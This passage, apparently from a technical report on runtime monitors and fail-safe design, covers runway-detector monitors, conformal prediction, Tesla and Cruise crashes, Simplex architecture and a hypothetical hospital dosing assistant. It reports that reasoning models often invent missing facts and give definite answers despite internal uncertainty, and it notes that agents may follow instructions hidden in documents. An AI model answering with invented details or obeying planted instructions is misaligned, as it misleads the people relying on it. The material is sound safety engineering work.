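To measure the effect, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect distribution monitor, one that rejects every unfamiliar image and accepts every familiar one. They tested it with 27 sets of unfamiliar images and two kinds of model. Some sets contained objects the model had no label for, so it could not classify them correctly. Even there, the perfect monitor missed more than 7% of the model's errors in most tests. The monitor did worse when the unfamiliar images were blurred, brightened or altered to cause errors.

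In service, the share of missed errors could be much larger, because unfamiliar inputs may be rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images are unfamiliar, and the model gets all of them wrong, along with 6.3% of the other 9,900. That makes 724 errors, and a perfect distribution monitor would catch only 100 of them, or 14%.

Guérin and colleagues found that a monitor's ranking for spotting unfamiliar images was a poor guide to its ranking for catching errors. They conclude that researchers should judge monitors by the errors they catch. In a safety-critical system, there is still good reason to reject some unfamiliar inputs that the model would have handled correctly, because nobody has evidence that it will handle the next one correctly.

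### The runway experiment

Dario and colleagues tested all three kinds of monitor on one runway detector, YOLOv5-n, a small object-detection model suited to real-time use. They trained it on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and used 1,458 images of five others for validation. The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of another 79 runways.

The detector draws a box around a runway. A box counted as correct only if the area it shared with the true box was at least 70% of the total area the two covered, rather than the usual 50%. An image counted as wrong if the detector missed a runway or drew an incorrect box.

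The researchers arranged the monitors in series:

1. The domain monitor checks the aircraft's position and attitude against the landing cone, but not the weather.
2. The distribution monitor measures the image's brightness, colour saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are) and amount of edges. It rejects the image if any of these is extreme compared with the training images.
3. The detector processes the image.
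4. The behaviour monitor takes a set of numbers from the detector's last internal layer for each runway it has marked. It rejects the image if those numbers fall outside the ranges found in correct detections during training.

The domain and distribution monitors come first because they do not need the detector's output. For a test of *n* images, the researchers calculated three measures:

- safety gain = (wrong images that the monitor rejected) ÷ *n*
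- residual hazard = (wrong images that the monitor accepted) ÷ *n*
- availability cost = (right images that the monitor rejected) ÷ *n*

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the detector's own error rate, which was 20.2%. The last column of the table follows from the other three.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
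| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Domain | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Distribution | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Behaviour | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| Domain and distribution | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Domain and behaviour | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| Distribution and behaviour | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 18.0% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors caught nearly half of the images the system got wrong. Dario and colleagues take this as evidence that the three kinds of monitor complement each other, since each adds to the safety gain. However, the combination also rejected 41% of all images, and rejecting that many at random would have caught about 41% of the errors. The system was wrong on 17.7% of the images that got through, only slightly less often than with no monitor.

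The behaviour monitor was the most selective. It rejected 10.6% of the images and caught 19.8% of the errors, almost twice as many as random rejection would have.

The domain monitor is supposed to reject images from outside the landing cone even when the detector gets them right, so availability cost is a harsh measure of its performance. The monitor rejected about 450 images, and the detector had got 78% of them right. If the hospital's rule for questions about newborns were applied here, accepting any of those images would have counted as a failure.

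#### Corrupted images

The researchers then corrupted the test images with changes in brightness, defocus blur, frosted blur, fog and random noise, each at three levels of severity. This produced 15 altered versions of each image, 33,180 in total. They left the position data unchanged, so the domain monitor could not detect the corruption, and they tested only the other two monitors. The table shows some of the results.

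| Images | Detector wrong | Rejected by distribution monitor | Rejected by behaviour monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrupted | 20.2% | 19.1% | 10.6% |
| Light fog | 24.2% | 40.0% | 12.6% |
| Heavy fog | 29.3% | 94.7% | 17.0% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 19.4% | 17.0% |
| Heavy defocus blur | 61.6% | 100% | 28.4% |
| Heavy noise | 81.6% | 100% | 13.2% |

The distribution monitor rejected every image in heavy defocus blur or heavy noise, so it let no errors through. In heavy fog it rejected 95% of the images, although the detector was still right about 71% of them. It largely missed medium frosted blur, which nearly doubled the detector's errors but hardly changed the share of images rejected. This blur probably leaves the four measured properties close to normal.

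In heavy noise, the behaviour monitor missed most of the detector's errors, rejecting only 13% of images when the detector was wrong on 82%. One possible reason is that the monitor checks the detector's markings, and there may be none to check when the detector finds no runway. A designer could treat "no runway found" as an alarm in itself whenever the position sensors show that a runway should be in view.

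Dario and colleagues conclude that these monitors reject too many good images for safety-critical use. They chose simple methods to illustrate the principle, and their detector was already weak, so the figures do not show the best that monitors can do. But a team that proposes a better monitor should report the same three measures and compare the results with those from rejecting images at random.

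### Setting the threshold

Most monitors calculate a score, and engineers have to choose the value at which the monitor rejects an input. One method is to reject inputs that fall at the extremes of the training data. Dario and colleagues give the example of a 1% cut-off for each of four image properties, which would reject about 4% of the training images if the properties varied independently. Their monitor rejected 19% of the uncorrupted test images, which showed different runways and included views from outside the landing cone. A threshold set on training images can therefore cause far more rejections in service than engineers expect, and it is safer to set it on separate images from new runways.

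Guérin and colleagues instead chose the threshold with the best F1 score, which balances the share of errors caught against the share of alarms that are correct. This is convenient for comparing monitors, but it doesn't account for how much harm each mistake does. Suppose a call to the pharmacist does 1 unit of harm and a wrong dose does 500. Giving an answer that has a probability *p* of being wrong then has an expected harm of 500 × *p*, so the assistant should withhold any answer with *p* above 1 in 500. To apply this rule, the hospital needs a score that it can convert into an error probability.

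#### Selective prediction

In *selective prediction*, a system answers only when its score passes a threshold. Engineers measure *coverage* (the share of inputs the system answers) and the error rate among those answers at many thresholds, then look for a threshold that meets the required error rate with acceptable coverage.

The runway monitors can be compared in the same way. The behaviour monitor alone had 89% coverage and an 18.1% error rate on the images it accepted. Adding the other two monitors reduced coverage by about a third, to 59%, but only lowered the error rate to 17.7%. As a system rejects more inputs, the error rate falls steadily if the score is good and stays the same if the score is unrelated to errors.

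Engineers need fresh data to confirm the error rate at the threshold they choose. If they try 20 thresholds on the same test set and pick the best, its result will partly reflect luck. If the system answers 60% of cases, they would have to collect about 5,000 new cases to get the 2,995 error-free answers that support an error rate limit of 1 in 1,000.

#### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* is a way to set a threshold with a guaranteed error rate, using the same ranking argument that Christensen and colleagues applied to their affinity threshold. For the runway detector, it could work as follows:

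1. Engineers collect 999 labelled images that played no part in training the detector.
2. For each image, they measure how many pixels the detector's box would have to grow on every side to enclose the whole runway.
3. They sort these margins from smallest to largest and take the 950th. Suppose it is 12 pixels.
4. In operation, the software enlarges every box by 12 pixels on each side.

If the new image comes from the same source as the other 999, the enlarged box then has at least a 95% chance of enclosing the runway. This is because the new image's margin is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, and 950 of those places are within the limit. The argument works for any detector, although a poor one needs larger margins.

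The software can also use the enlarged box to decide when to abstain. If a distant runway is only 20 pixels wide, a box with 12 extra pixels on each side is probably too imprecise to show whether the aircraft is lined up, so the monitor could reject it. However, the 95% applies to all images taken together and may not hold for those left after such rejections.

The 95% guarantee is an average and may not hold in each type of weather. Suppose 90% of the 999 images show clear weather and 10% show haze, and the 12-pixel margin is enough for 97% of the clear images and 77% of the hazy ones. The average is 0.90 × 97% + 0.10 × 77% = 95%. At an airport where half the approaches are in haze, it falls to 0.50 × 97% + 0.50 × 77% = 87%, because the new images have a different mix of weather from the original 999.

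As with the detector's miss rates, engineers can reweight the images for a known share of haze, but not for snow if they have no snowy images. The calculation also does not detect a change in the weather, so a system that uses conformal prediction still needs a domain or distribution monitor. Detecting slow changes across many cases requires a separate check of accumulated records.

Strict guarantees need a lot of data. The hospital's limit for dangerous doses is an error rate of 1 in 7,300. To guarantee that rate, engineers need at least 7,299 labelled examples. If they have exactly that many, the threshold is the worst score among them.

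### False alarms when most inputs are fine

Most of a monitor's alarms can be false even if it catches most inputs outside the operating domain and wrongly rejects few inside it. Suppose it checks 10,000 inputs, of which 100 (1%) lie outside the domain. If it catches 90% of those, it raises 90 correct alarms and misses 10 inputs. If it wrongly rejects 5% of the other 9,900, it raises 495 false alarms. Only 90 of the 585 alarms, about 15%, are correct.

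| Case (illustrative) | Alarms | Right alarms | Missed inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 585 | 90 (15%) | 10 |
| Catches 99% instead of 90% | 594 | 99 (17%) | 1 |
| Wrongly rejects 1% instead of 5% | 189 | 90 (48%) | 10 |
| 10% of inputs lie outside instead of 1% | 1,350 | 900 (67%) | 100 |

Detecting more of the inputs outside the domain barely changes the share of alarms that are correct, because false alarms come from the much larger group of inputs inside it. The last row shows why that share alone is a poor measure of safety. When 10% of inputs lie outside the domain, a much larger share of the same monitor's alarms are correct, but it also misses ten times as many outside inputs.

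At 200 questions a day, the dosing assistant would receive 10,000 questions in 50 days. The monitor in the first row would send about 12 questions a day to a pharmacist, ten of them needlessly, which is just within the hospital's limit on needless refusals. It would also miss about 73 outside questions a year, which is a bigger problem because the hospital allowed only five dangerous answers a year from outside the domain. To meet that limit, the monitor would have to catch more than 99% of outside questions.

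Epic's sepsis model raised about seven false alarms for every real one at the University of Michigan, and clinicians who see that many false alarms may respond more slowly to the next alert. Tests of a monitor should therefore measure what staff do after an alarm.

### Questions that a language model should not answer

Monitors for language models use the same general approaches. *GOLD* (2021), a paper on detecting out-of-scope questions in conversation, describes software that rejects a question if the model's highest probability for any answer is below a threshold, or if the question is too far from known in-scope examples. Software can also reject a question if the model's repeated predictions for it vary widely. Distance is a weak check for the dosing assistant because "adult dose" and "newborn dose" are close in wording.

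It would be more convenient if the model itself declined to answer. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested how well 20 models do this, using 20 datasets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions. The questions are unanswerable for reasons such as a false premise, an unknown fact or missing details. In one example, which closely resembles the dosing assistant's work, the owner of a dog prescribed 5 mg/kg of a drug asks how much to give but does not mention the dog's weight.

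The main measure was the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. It ranged from nearly all on a set of questions with unknown answers to almost none on MediQ, a medical dataset. The average was almost the same for Llama models of all sizes from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters.

Training models to reason step by step made abstention worse. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the models they were built from and found that abstention fell by 24% on average. It fell even in mathematics and science, the subjects this training emphasises. The reasoning models often invented the missing information. Their written reasoning sometimes expressed uncertainty, but they still gave a definite final answer.

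Allowing the model s1.1 to write longer reasoning improved its accuracy but did not help it abstain from answering, and on one dataset made it abstain less. The researchers suspect that training rewards models for definite answers. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

A later paper, *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), similarly reports that reasoning models represented internally whether a problem was solvable, but did not abstain when it was unsolvable. If this holds more widely, a behaviour monitor that reads the model's internal activity could catch unsolvable questions that the model answers anyway, provided the supplier gives access to that activity.

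These results are uncertain partly because a language model judged the answers in AbstentionBench, and it agreed with human judgements in 88% of a sample. The tests also used models from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may abstain more reliably. However, the benchmark counted caveats and partial answers as abstention. An assistant that stated the adult dose and added a warning about the patient's age could pass the benchmark but would fail the hospital's test.

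Instructions help to some extent. Kirichenko and colleagues found that models told when to abstain did so more often, without many more needless refusals. The hospital should include such instructions because they take almost no effort to add, but it should not rely on them alone.

#### Stated confidence and separate checks

The hospital could also ask the assistant how confident it is and reject answers below, say, 95%. Kirichenko and colleagues cite several studies in which the confidence that models stated in words was unreliable and generalised poorly to new tasks. They also cite work which found that additional training made stated confidence more reliable, and that larger models, when prompted in the right way, give probabilities that are better calibrated, meaning that answers given with 95% confidence are closer to being right 95% of the time.

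Even a calibrated confidence figure would be too coarse here if reported in whole percentages, because it could not distinguish a 1 in 200 chance of error from a 1 in 7,300 chance. The same model also produces both the answer and the confidence figure, so whatever caused an error in the dose may also distort the confidence figure.

Separate checks can use information that the model lacks or fails to use. A fixed rule that looks for a missing patient weight, or a second model that checks whether the retrieved passages are sufficient to answer the question, can block an answer regardless of the assistant's stated confidence. The hospital should use fixed rules to check information recorded on the form, and a second model where the check depends on the meaning of the text. Stated confidence can then help rank the remaining answers for pharmacists to review.

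### Stated limits and enforced limits: Tesla Autopilot

A manufacturer can know where its system should not operate and still let people use it there. Tesla's Autopilot steers a car and controls its speed while the driver supervises. *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), covers a crash near Williston, Florida, on 7 May 2016, in which a Tesla Model S hit a semitrailer. The NTSB investigates US transport accidents and makes recommendations but cannot order changes.

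The fatal 2016 Autopilot crash in Florida happened on a divided road with occasional intersections. Tesla had warned owners not to use Autopilot on such roads, but the software allowed automated steering there at up to 90 miles an hour, according to Claims Journal's *NTSB Says Tesla Automation Contributed to 2016 Fatal Florida Crash* (2017). The NTSB's chairman said that the system had "worked as designed". The board recommended that manufacturers build in safeguards to prevent drivers from using such systems in conditions they were not designed for. Five other manufacturers replied with their plans, but Tesla had not officially responded when the board's chair wrote to the company in 2021, as Transport Topics' *NTSB Wants Tesla to Limit Where Autopilot Can Operate* reported.

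The regulator that can require recalls is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). It reviewed 956 crashes reported up to August 2023 and set aside about half, mostly because data were lacking, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was not in use. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) sorts the other 467 into three groups:

- 211 in which the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver had time to respond to
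- 145 in which the car left the road where grip was poor, for instance on wet roads
- 111 in which the car left the road after the driver had switched off the automated steering by accident

Some of the crashes on slippery roads happened in conditions outside Tesla's recommendations. As at Williston, Tesla had stated a limit that the software did not enforce.

Tesla says drivers must always pay attention, but crash data suggest that many did not. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), the hazard was visible for at least five seconds before impact in 59 of the 109 frontal crashes with enough data. In 82% of the 135 incidents where investigators could identify the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all. The drivers had still passed the checks Tesla then used to monitor engagement, so passing those checks was poor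 evidence of attention.

The investigation shows a recurring type of failure, but these numbers do not show how often it causes crashes per mile. NHTSA notes that Tesla's cars mostly report crashes in which airbags or similar devices deploy, and that only 18% of crashes reported to US police involve airbags.

#### The recall and later findings

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million vehicles and updated their software remotely. According to Teslarati, the update added checks when drivers switched on the automated steering and when they used it outside controlled-access highways, and it suspended the feature for drivers who were repeatedly inattentive. These measures made misuse harder but did not confine the system to the roads it was designed for.

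NHTSA opened a query into the recall in April 2024. Its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes after the update and Tesla's statement that part of the remedy was opt-in and easy for drivers to reverse. In tests with the cabin camera covered, the agency found no difference in the timing of driver warnings before and after the update, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). By 28 January 2026, 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled vehicles (99%) had the remedy, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), but this figure doesn't show whether the remedy works.

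The NTSB made its recommendation about safeguards under two numbers. NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* lists one of them, H-17-43, as closed on 15 September 2024. The board can close a recommendation even if the response was unacceptable, so the closing date alone does not show that manufacturers complied.

The problem extends beyond Tesla. NTSB (2026) concluded that drivers' overreliance on Ford's hands-free BlueCruise system contributed to two fatal crashes in 2024, in which the cars failed to stop for stationary vehicles. The board has since asked the US Department of Transportation for guidelines that address the known limits of such systems. The subjects include maximum operating speeds, misuse and complacency. A car can reliably enforce a maximum operating speed because it already measures its speed.

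A visibility limit is harder to enforce because the car must first detect that visibility has deteriorated. In March 2026, NHTSA (2026) upgraded an investigation of Tesla's more advanced system, Full Self-Driving, which has a check for poor camera visibility. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system either failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no warning until immediately before the crash. It also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. The investigation continues and covers an updated version of the check. A test of such a monitor should record how many seconds of warning it gives, because an alarm that comes too late for the driver to react would otherwise count as a success.

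## Designing what the system does at its limits

After a monitor raises an alarm, the system has to respond in a way that leaves people safer than if it had carried on. *Fail-safe behaviour* is a designed response that brings the system to a *safe state*, in which the remaining risk is acceptable, when it fails or leaves its operating domain. The right safe state depends on the hazard and how much time is left.

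### Stopping, reducing function or using a backup

A system at its limits can stop, continue with reduced function (*graceful degradation*), or continue on a backup.

Stopping suits a factory press because the hazard is the press's own movement, but stopping takes time. If the press needs 0.3 seconds to stop and a worker's hand moves at 1.6 metres a second, the hand travels 48 cm before the press stops. The light beams that detect the hand must therefore be at least 48 cm from the press.

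The right safe state depends on the vehicle. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives several examples. Ground vehicles and aircraft that land vertically can come to rest in a safe place, fixed-wing aircraft can circle in clear airspace, and spacecraft can enter a safe orbit. An aeroplane can't stop in the air, so if it loses its autopilot, a backup or a pilot must keep it flying.

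Reduced function suits a system when people can work without some of its features. For example, if the dosing assistant's language model fails, the hospital can still let nurses search the drug guide.

One system may need several safe states. For the runway detector, they might look like this.

| Failure | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft has not yet entered the landing cone | Show "unavailable" | The crew does not need the marking yet |
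| The lens fogs over 5 km from the runway | Remove the marking and use a radio landing aid | The crew has time to change methods |
| The marking jumps to a taxiway close to the ground | Remove the marking and abandon the landing | The crew may already be following the wrong marking |
| The detector fails after the crew has abandoned the landing | Keep climbing | The climb does not depend on the detector |

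Refusing to answer can also cause harm. The earlier rule, to withhold any answer with more than a 1 in 500 chance of being wrong, assumed that calling the pharmacist does little harm. If the question is about an urgent antidote and the delay does 50 units of harm, against 500 for a wrong dose, the threshold rises to 1 in 10. An assistant that was wrong that often would be unacceptable, so the hospital needs a third option for antidotes, such as a button that opens a page pharmacists have already approved.

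### Working out the time budget

Detection, decision and transition must all finish before the hazard occurs. A system can be heading for an accident while it still meets every safety limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. The car hasn't hit anything, but it can no longer stop in time. For a car moving at speed *v* that brakes with deceleration *a* after a delay *t*, the distance it needs is

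*d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*a*

The monitor has to act while the car is still at least *d* from the wall.

Suppose the runway detector starts marking a taxiway as the runway when the aircraft is 90 m above the ground, and the aircraft must stop descending by 60 m. At 70 metres a second on a 3° path, it loses about 3.7 m of height a second, so the whole response must take no more than 8.2 seconds.

| Step | Crew abandons the landing | Autopilot abandons the landing |
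|---|---|---|
| The monitor detects the fault | 1.0 s | 1.0 s |
| Software selects the response | 0.2 s | 0.2 s |
| The crew notices the alert and decides | 5.0 s | none |
| The aircraft stops descending | 3.0 s | 3.0 s |
| Total | 9.2 s | 4.2 s |

The crew's response takes a second too long, and the aircraft ends up about 4 m too low. The crew would have enough time if the fault began at 94 m or higher, and the autopilot would have enough if it began at 76 m or higher. Below those heights, the landing must not depend on the detector.

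These figures should come from the slow end of each measured range. A time budget based on averages would be too short whenever the crew or the software took longer than usual, unless other steps were quick enough to make up the difference.

### A simple controller that takes over

In the *Simplex architecture*, a simple, verified controller takes over when a complex one approaches an unsafe condition. *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, traces the name to a 1998 paper by Seto and colleagues and quotes a later description of the idea as using "simplicity to control complexity". *Runtime assurance* is the broader term for checking a system while it runs and overriding it if necessary.

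ASTM International, a standards body, sets out an architecture for aircraft in F3269, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). ASTM developed it mainly for uncrewed aircraft. It works in this order:

1. The *complex function*, such as an AI autopilot, proposes a command.
2. An *input manager* checks that sensor data are valid and consistent with each other.
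3. A *safety monitor* checks whether the command or the aircraft's behaviour has crossed a trigger threshold. The threshold sits inside the true safety limit, leaving room for the response.
4. If it has, a *switch* disconnects the complex function and connects a *recovery function*, such as a simple autopilot that levels the wings and climbs.
5. The recovery function keeps the aircraft within the safety limit and, where possible, brings it back inside the threshold.
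6. The monitor may then return control to the complex function.

If control returns as soon as the aircraft is back inside the threshold, it may switch rapidly back and forth between the two controllers, which engineers call chattering. A *latched* design avoids this by keeping the recovery function in control until a separate condition is met, such as a person checking the system.

A designer can rely on this arrangement only where the monitor can detect trouble and a recovery function can deal with it. Suppose the monitor works on 90% of a drone's planned route and the recovery function on 80%. Both could work together on as little as 70% of the route or as much as 80%. ASTM requires designers to keep the system within the area where both work.

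The approach is attractive for AI because engineers don't have to prove that the AI is always right. They can also update it without repeating the whole verification of the safety components. But ASTM advises against using runtime assurance to make up for a poorly designed complex function, and the approach makes several assumptions:

- The recovery function must start from a state it can recover from.
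- The monitor and recovery function must keep running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If the operating system crashes and takes the safety controller with it, the protection is gone.
- Engineers must develop the safety components to the level of assurance that the complex function's job requires. For a safety-critical job, Nagarajan and colleagues explain, the monitor, switch and recovery function all need the highest level.

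*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) relaxes the need to verify the backup controller in advance. Instead, software checks the controllers' commands during operation. In one case study, it prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft flown by neural networks, even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands. With this approach, developers must show that the checks are correct and fast enough.

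Simplex fits the runway detector less well than it fits an autopilot. A monitor can use an aircraft's height and speed and a terrain map to calculate whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground. But it can check whether the detector has marked the wrong runway only if it has another source for the runway's position. For the dosing assistant, the nearest equivalent to a recovery function is a calculator or the guide page.

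### The F-16 that recovered without its pilot

In May 2016, a student pilot flying over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues report that his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. A cockpit warning sounded, and his instructor, flying nearby, told him three times to recover.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force had begun fitting to its F-16s in 2014, then rolled the wings level and pulled up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground, about three seconds from impact at the rate it had been falling. Handing control to the pilot would not have helped, because the pilot's condition had caused the emergency.

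Auto GCAS works partly because its job is narrow. The hazard is clear, and one manoeuvre that every pilot knows deals with it. The developers also ranked preventing collisions only third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. For example, the system must not take over during landing or aerial refuelling, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed.

This order reflects how pilots respond to false alarms. One pilot told researchers that a single needless pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. To find out when a pull-up would feel needless, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive towards the ground at various angles and speeds and recover when they felt they had to. Based on the results, the developers decided that the system should wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained before the last moment when a pull-up would still clear the ground.

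### Fixed limits and redundant channels

A fixed limit is simpler than a second controller. If a machine accepts commands from −1 to 1, software can *clamp* each command *u* by replacing it with max(−1, min(1, *u*)), so that 3 becomes 1. Clamping is sufficient only if every value within the limits is safe in every condition, which is rarely true of doses.

Clamping would be dangerous for the dosing assistant. If the limit for a drug is 30 mg and the assistant produces 300 mg, clamping would show the nurse 30 mg, which looks normal but may still be far too much for this patient. The software should instead reject the answer and report the error. Even then, the limit won't catch errors inside the range, such as 20 mg when the right dose is 10 mg.

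Redundant channels do the same job in parallel. Comparing two channels can reveal a disagreement but not which one is wrong, so two suit a system that can stop. With three, the system can take a majority vote and continue. Redundancy depends on the channels seldom failing together. If fog blinds all three cameras on 1 approach in 1,000, the system fails at least that often, however good the voting is.

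Copies of a trained model share its weaknesses. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that redundancy remains vulnerable to shared faults and design faults, which are common in learned components. It describes using different algorithms or types of sensor to reduce shared failures. A radio landing aid would therefore add more protection to the runway detector than a second camera running the same model.

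European law leaves the choice of design open. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. Developers may achieve robustness through "technical redundancy solutions, which may include backup or fail-safe plans". Providers must take technical and organisational measures, but a backup is only one option, and the article does not specify how quickly a fallback must act or what safe state it must reach.

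### The Cruise crash and the minimal risk condition

In automated driving, the usual safe state is a *minimal risk condition*, in which the car has come to a stable stop. The car may reach it by pulling over. Despite the name, this condition does not guarantee the lowest possible risk, as a crash in San Francisco showed.

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence from reports that Cruise commissioned. Times are measured from the moment the taxi hit her.

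| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The taxi hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph, and its software wrongly classifies the crash as a side impact |
| 0.23 s | A front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | The taxi stops with her underneath |
| 1.83 s | The taxi starts to pull over |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect while it is still moving |
| 5.8 s | The software detects wheel slip and begins to slow the taxi |
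| 8.8 s | The taxi stops for good |

The taxi dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with severe injuries. The manoeuvre could have continued for up to 100 feet if the software had not reacted to the wheel slip. Her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout, but the software did not detect that somebody was under the car.

The taxi had stopped after 1.78 seconds, and the fallback then moved it out of this safer state. According to the reports, investigators found no hardware or software failure that caused the crash. The software followed its design, choosing whether to stay put or pull over based on the type of collision, the part of the car affected and the apparent severity. That choice depended on the perception system just after a crash, when its information about the surroundings was least reliable.

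Pulling over has a purpose, since a car stopped in the road can cause another crash or block an ambulance. Koopman suggests that criticism of Cruise's taxis for blocking traffic may have influenced the design. He argues that the car should at least have waited for remote staff, and that nobody should move a vehicle until they know where every vulnerable person is, including anyone underneath it.

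Waiting for a remote operator's approval would have blocked traffic for a few seconds, but it might not have been enough by itself. Remote staff saw video of the pedestrian on the bonnet, yet Cruise initially recorded the crash as a minor collision based on their account. An operator who thought it was minor might have approved the move. The stronger safeguard is for the car to stay still by default after any collision that may have involved a pedestrian, and to move only when there is specific evidence that the area under it is clear.

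In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. According to NHTSA's recall notice, additional movement after a crash "can increase the risk of injury or cause another crash".

### Handing control to a person

ASTM allows a person to be the recovery function, but it requires the recovery function to be available the moment the monitor selects it. This is demanding for someone who has been doing something else.

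*Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) measured how long drivers in a simulator needed to take back control from an automated car. Twenty-six people rode at 70 mph and took over when the car asked them to, once while watching the road and once while reading. The median time was about 4.6 seconds when watching and 6.1 seconds when reading, but individual times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. At 70 mph, a car travels about 140 m in 4.6 seconds and 800 m in 25.7 seconds.

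The takeovers in that experiment were not urgent, so drivers might respond faster in an emergency. But after taking the wheel, a driver still has to understand the situation. A design that allows six seconds would give too little time to about half of the drivers who were reading.

Even with plenty of time, a person may repeat the machine's mistake because of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion without enough independent checking. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 breast scans with help from what they believed was an AI system. Twelve of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

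| Radiologists' experience | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group gave the right rating less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Rating a scan takes more judgement than comparing a dose with a printed page, so these figures don't carry over directly to nurses. They still make the hospital's assumption that staff catch nine in ten dangerous answers look optimistic until it measures the rate.

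A person taking over from the system needs enough time, an alert that explains the problem, information that doesn't depend on the system, and regular practice. If any of these is missing, the designer should choose an automatic fallback or keep the system out of situations where someone would have to take over.

### When the dosing assistant declines to answer

The invented dosing assistant is in a safe state when a pharmacist has received the question and the nurse knows this. The screen might read: "No dose given, because the patient is under 18. The duty pharmacist received this question at 02:14. If you have no reply by 02:19, call the second pharmacist."

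The message should give the reason, since a nurse who doesn't know it may keep rewording the question. It should not include a "probable" dose, which could bias the nurse and the pharmacist. The pharmacist should receive the nurse's completed form, so nobody has to retype the patient's weight.

The hospital could set these illustrative time limits:

| Time without a reply | Urgent question | Routine question |
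|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | Duty pharmacist, by phone | Duty pharmacist, by message |
| 5 minutes | Second pharmacist | No change |
| 10 minutes | Senior doctor on call | No change |
| 30 minutes | No change | Second pharmacist |

In a life-threatening emergency, the nurse should call the emergency team at once and not use the assistant. Each ward also needs a printed guide in case the network fails, and somebody has to replace it whenever the pharmacists issue a new edition.

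With the claim check from the earlier example, the assistant would withhold about 16 answers a day, or 5,840 a year. If the duty pharmacist misses the time limit on 1 question in 10 and the second pharmacist independently misses 1 in 10 of those, about 58 questions a year go to the next step. But the same busy night may delay both pharmacists. If the second pharmacist misses half of the questions that the first one missed, the figure is 292. The hospital should measure how often both miss the limit, because withholding an answer is safe only if a pharmacist is available to respond instead.

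Some failures should shut down the whole assistant, not just block one answer. If the assistant finds an unapproved edition of the guide, it should stop answering and stay off until a pharmacist has checked the guide and restarted the assistant. NIST asks organisations to set thresholds in advance for bypassing or deactivating a system, and to assign responsibility for doing so. The night pharmacist should therefore have authority to switch off the assistant without first reaching a manager.

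### Limits for software agents

A software agent needs limits on its actions as well as its answers. *Least privilege* means giving an agent only the access it needs for the current task, and removing that access afterwards. The hospital could give its guide-editing agent a temporary login that works for only one draft page and expires after 15 minutes. If the agent misreads its instructions, it can damage only that page.

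Some actions need approval first because nobody can fully undo them. Restoring a draft is easy, but withdrawing a published dose doesn't help a patient who has already received it. A pharmacist should therefore approve each publication after seeing the old and new values. Ordinary software should produce that comparison from the files, since the agent's own summary could omit an unintended change. The hospital should reserve approvals for actions that can't be fully undone, because a pharmacist who approves 200 trivial edits a day will soon stop reading them.

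These limits have to be enforced outside the model. An instruction such as "do not edit the published guide" is only more text to the model, which may misread it or follow a conflicting instruction hidden in a document. The access rights described earlier avoid this problem, as long as the agent cannot change them and the software enforcing them has no flaw.

Stopping an agent can leave work half done. Suppose it has to change a maximum dose in both a table and a paragraph, and its login expires after the first edit. The draft then contains two different maximum doses. The safe state is the last approved version of the page, so the editing software should publish both changes together or neither.

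### Testing the fallback by injecting faults

A fallback may run so rarely that nobody notices it is broken. Testers can check it by *fault injection*, which means deliberately breaking parts of the system, as in chaos engineering. For the runway detector, they could start in a simulator with tests like these.

| Injected fault | Required response | Weakness the test could reveal |
|---|---|---|
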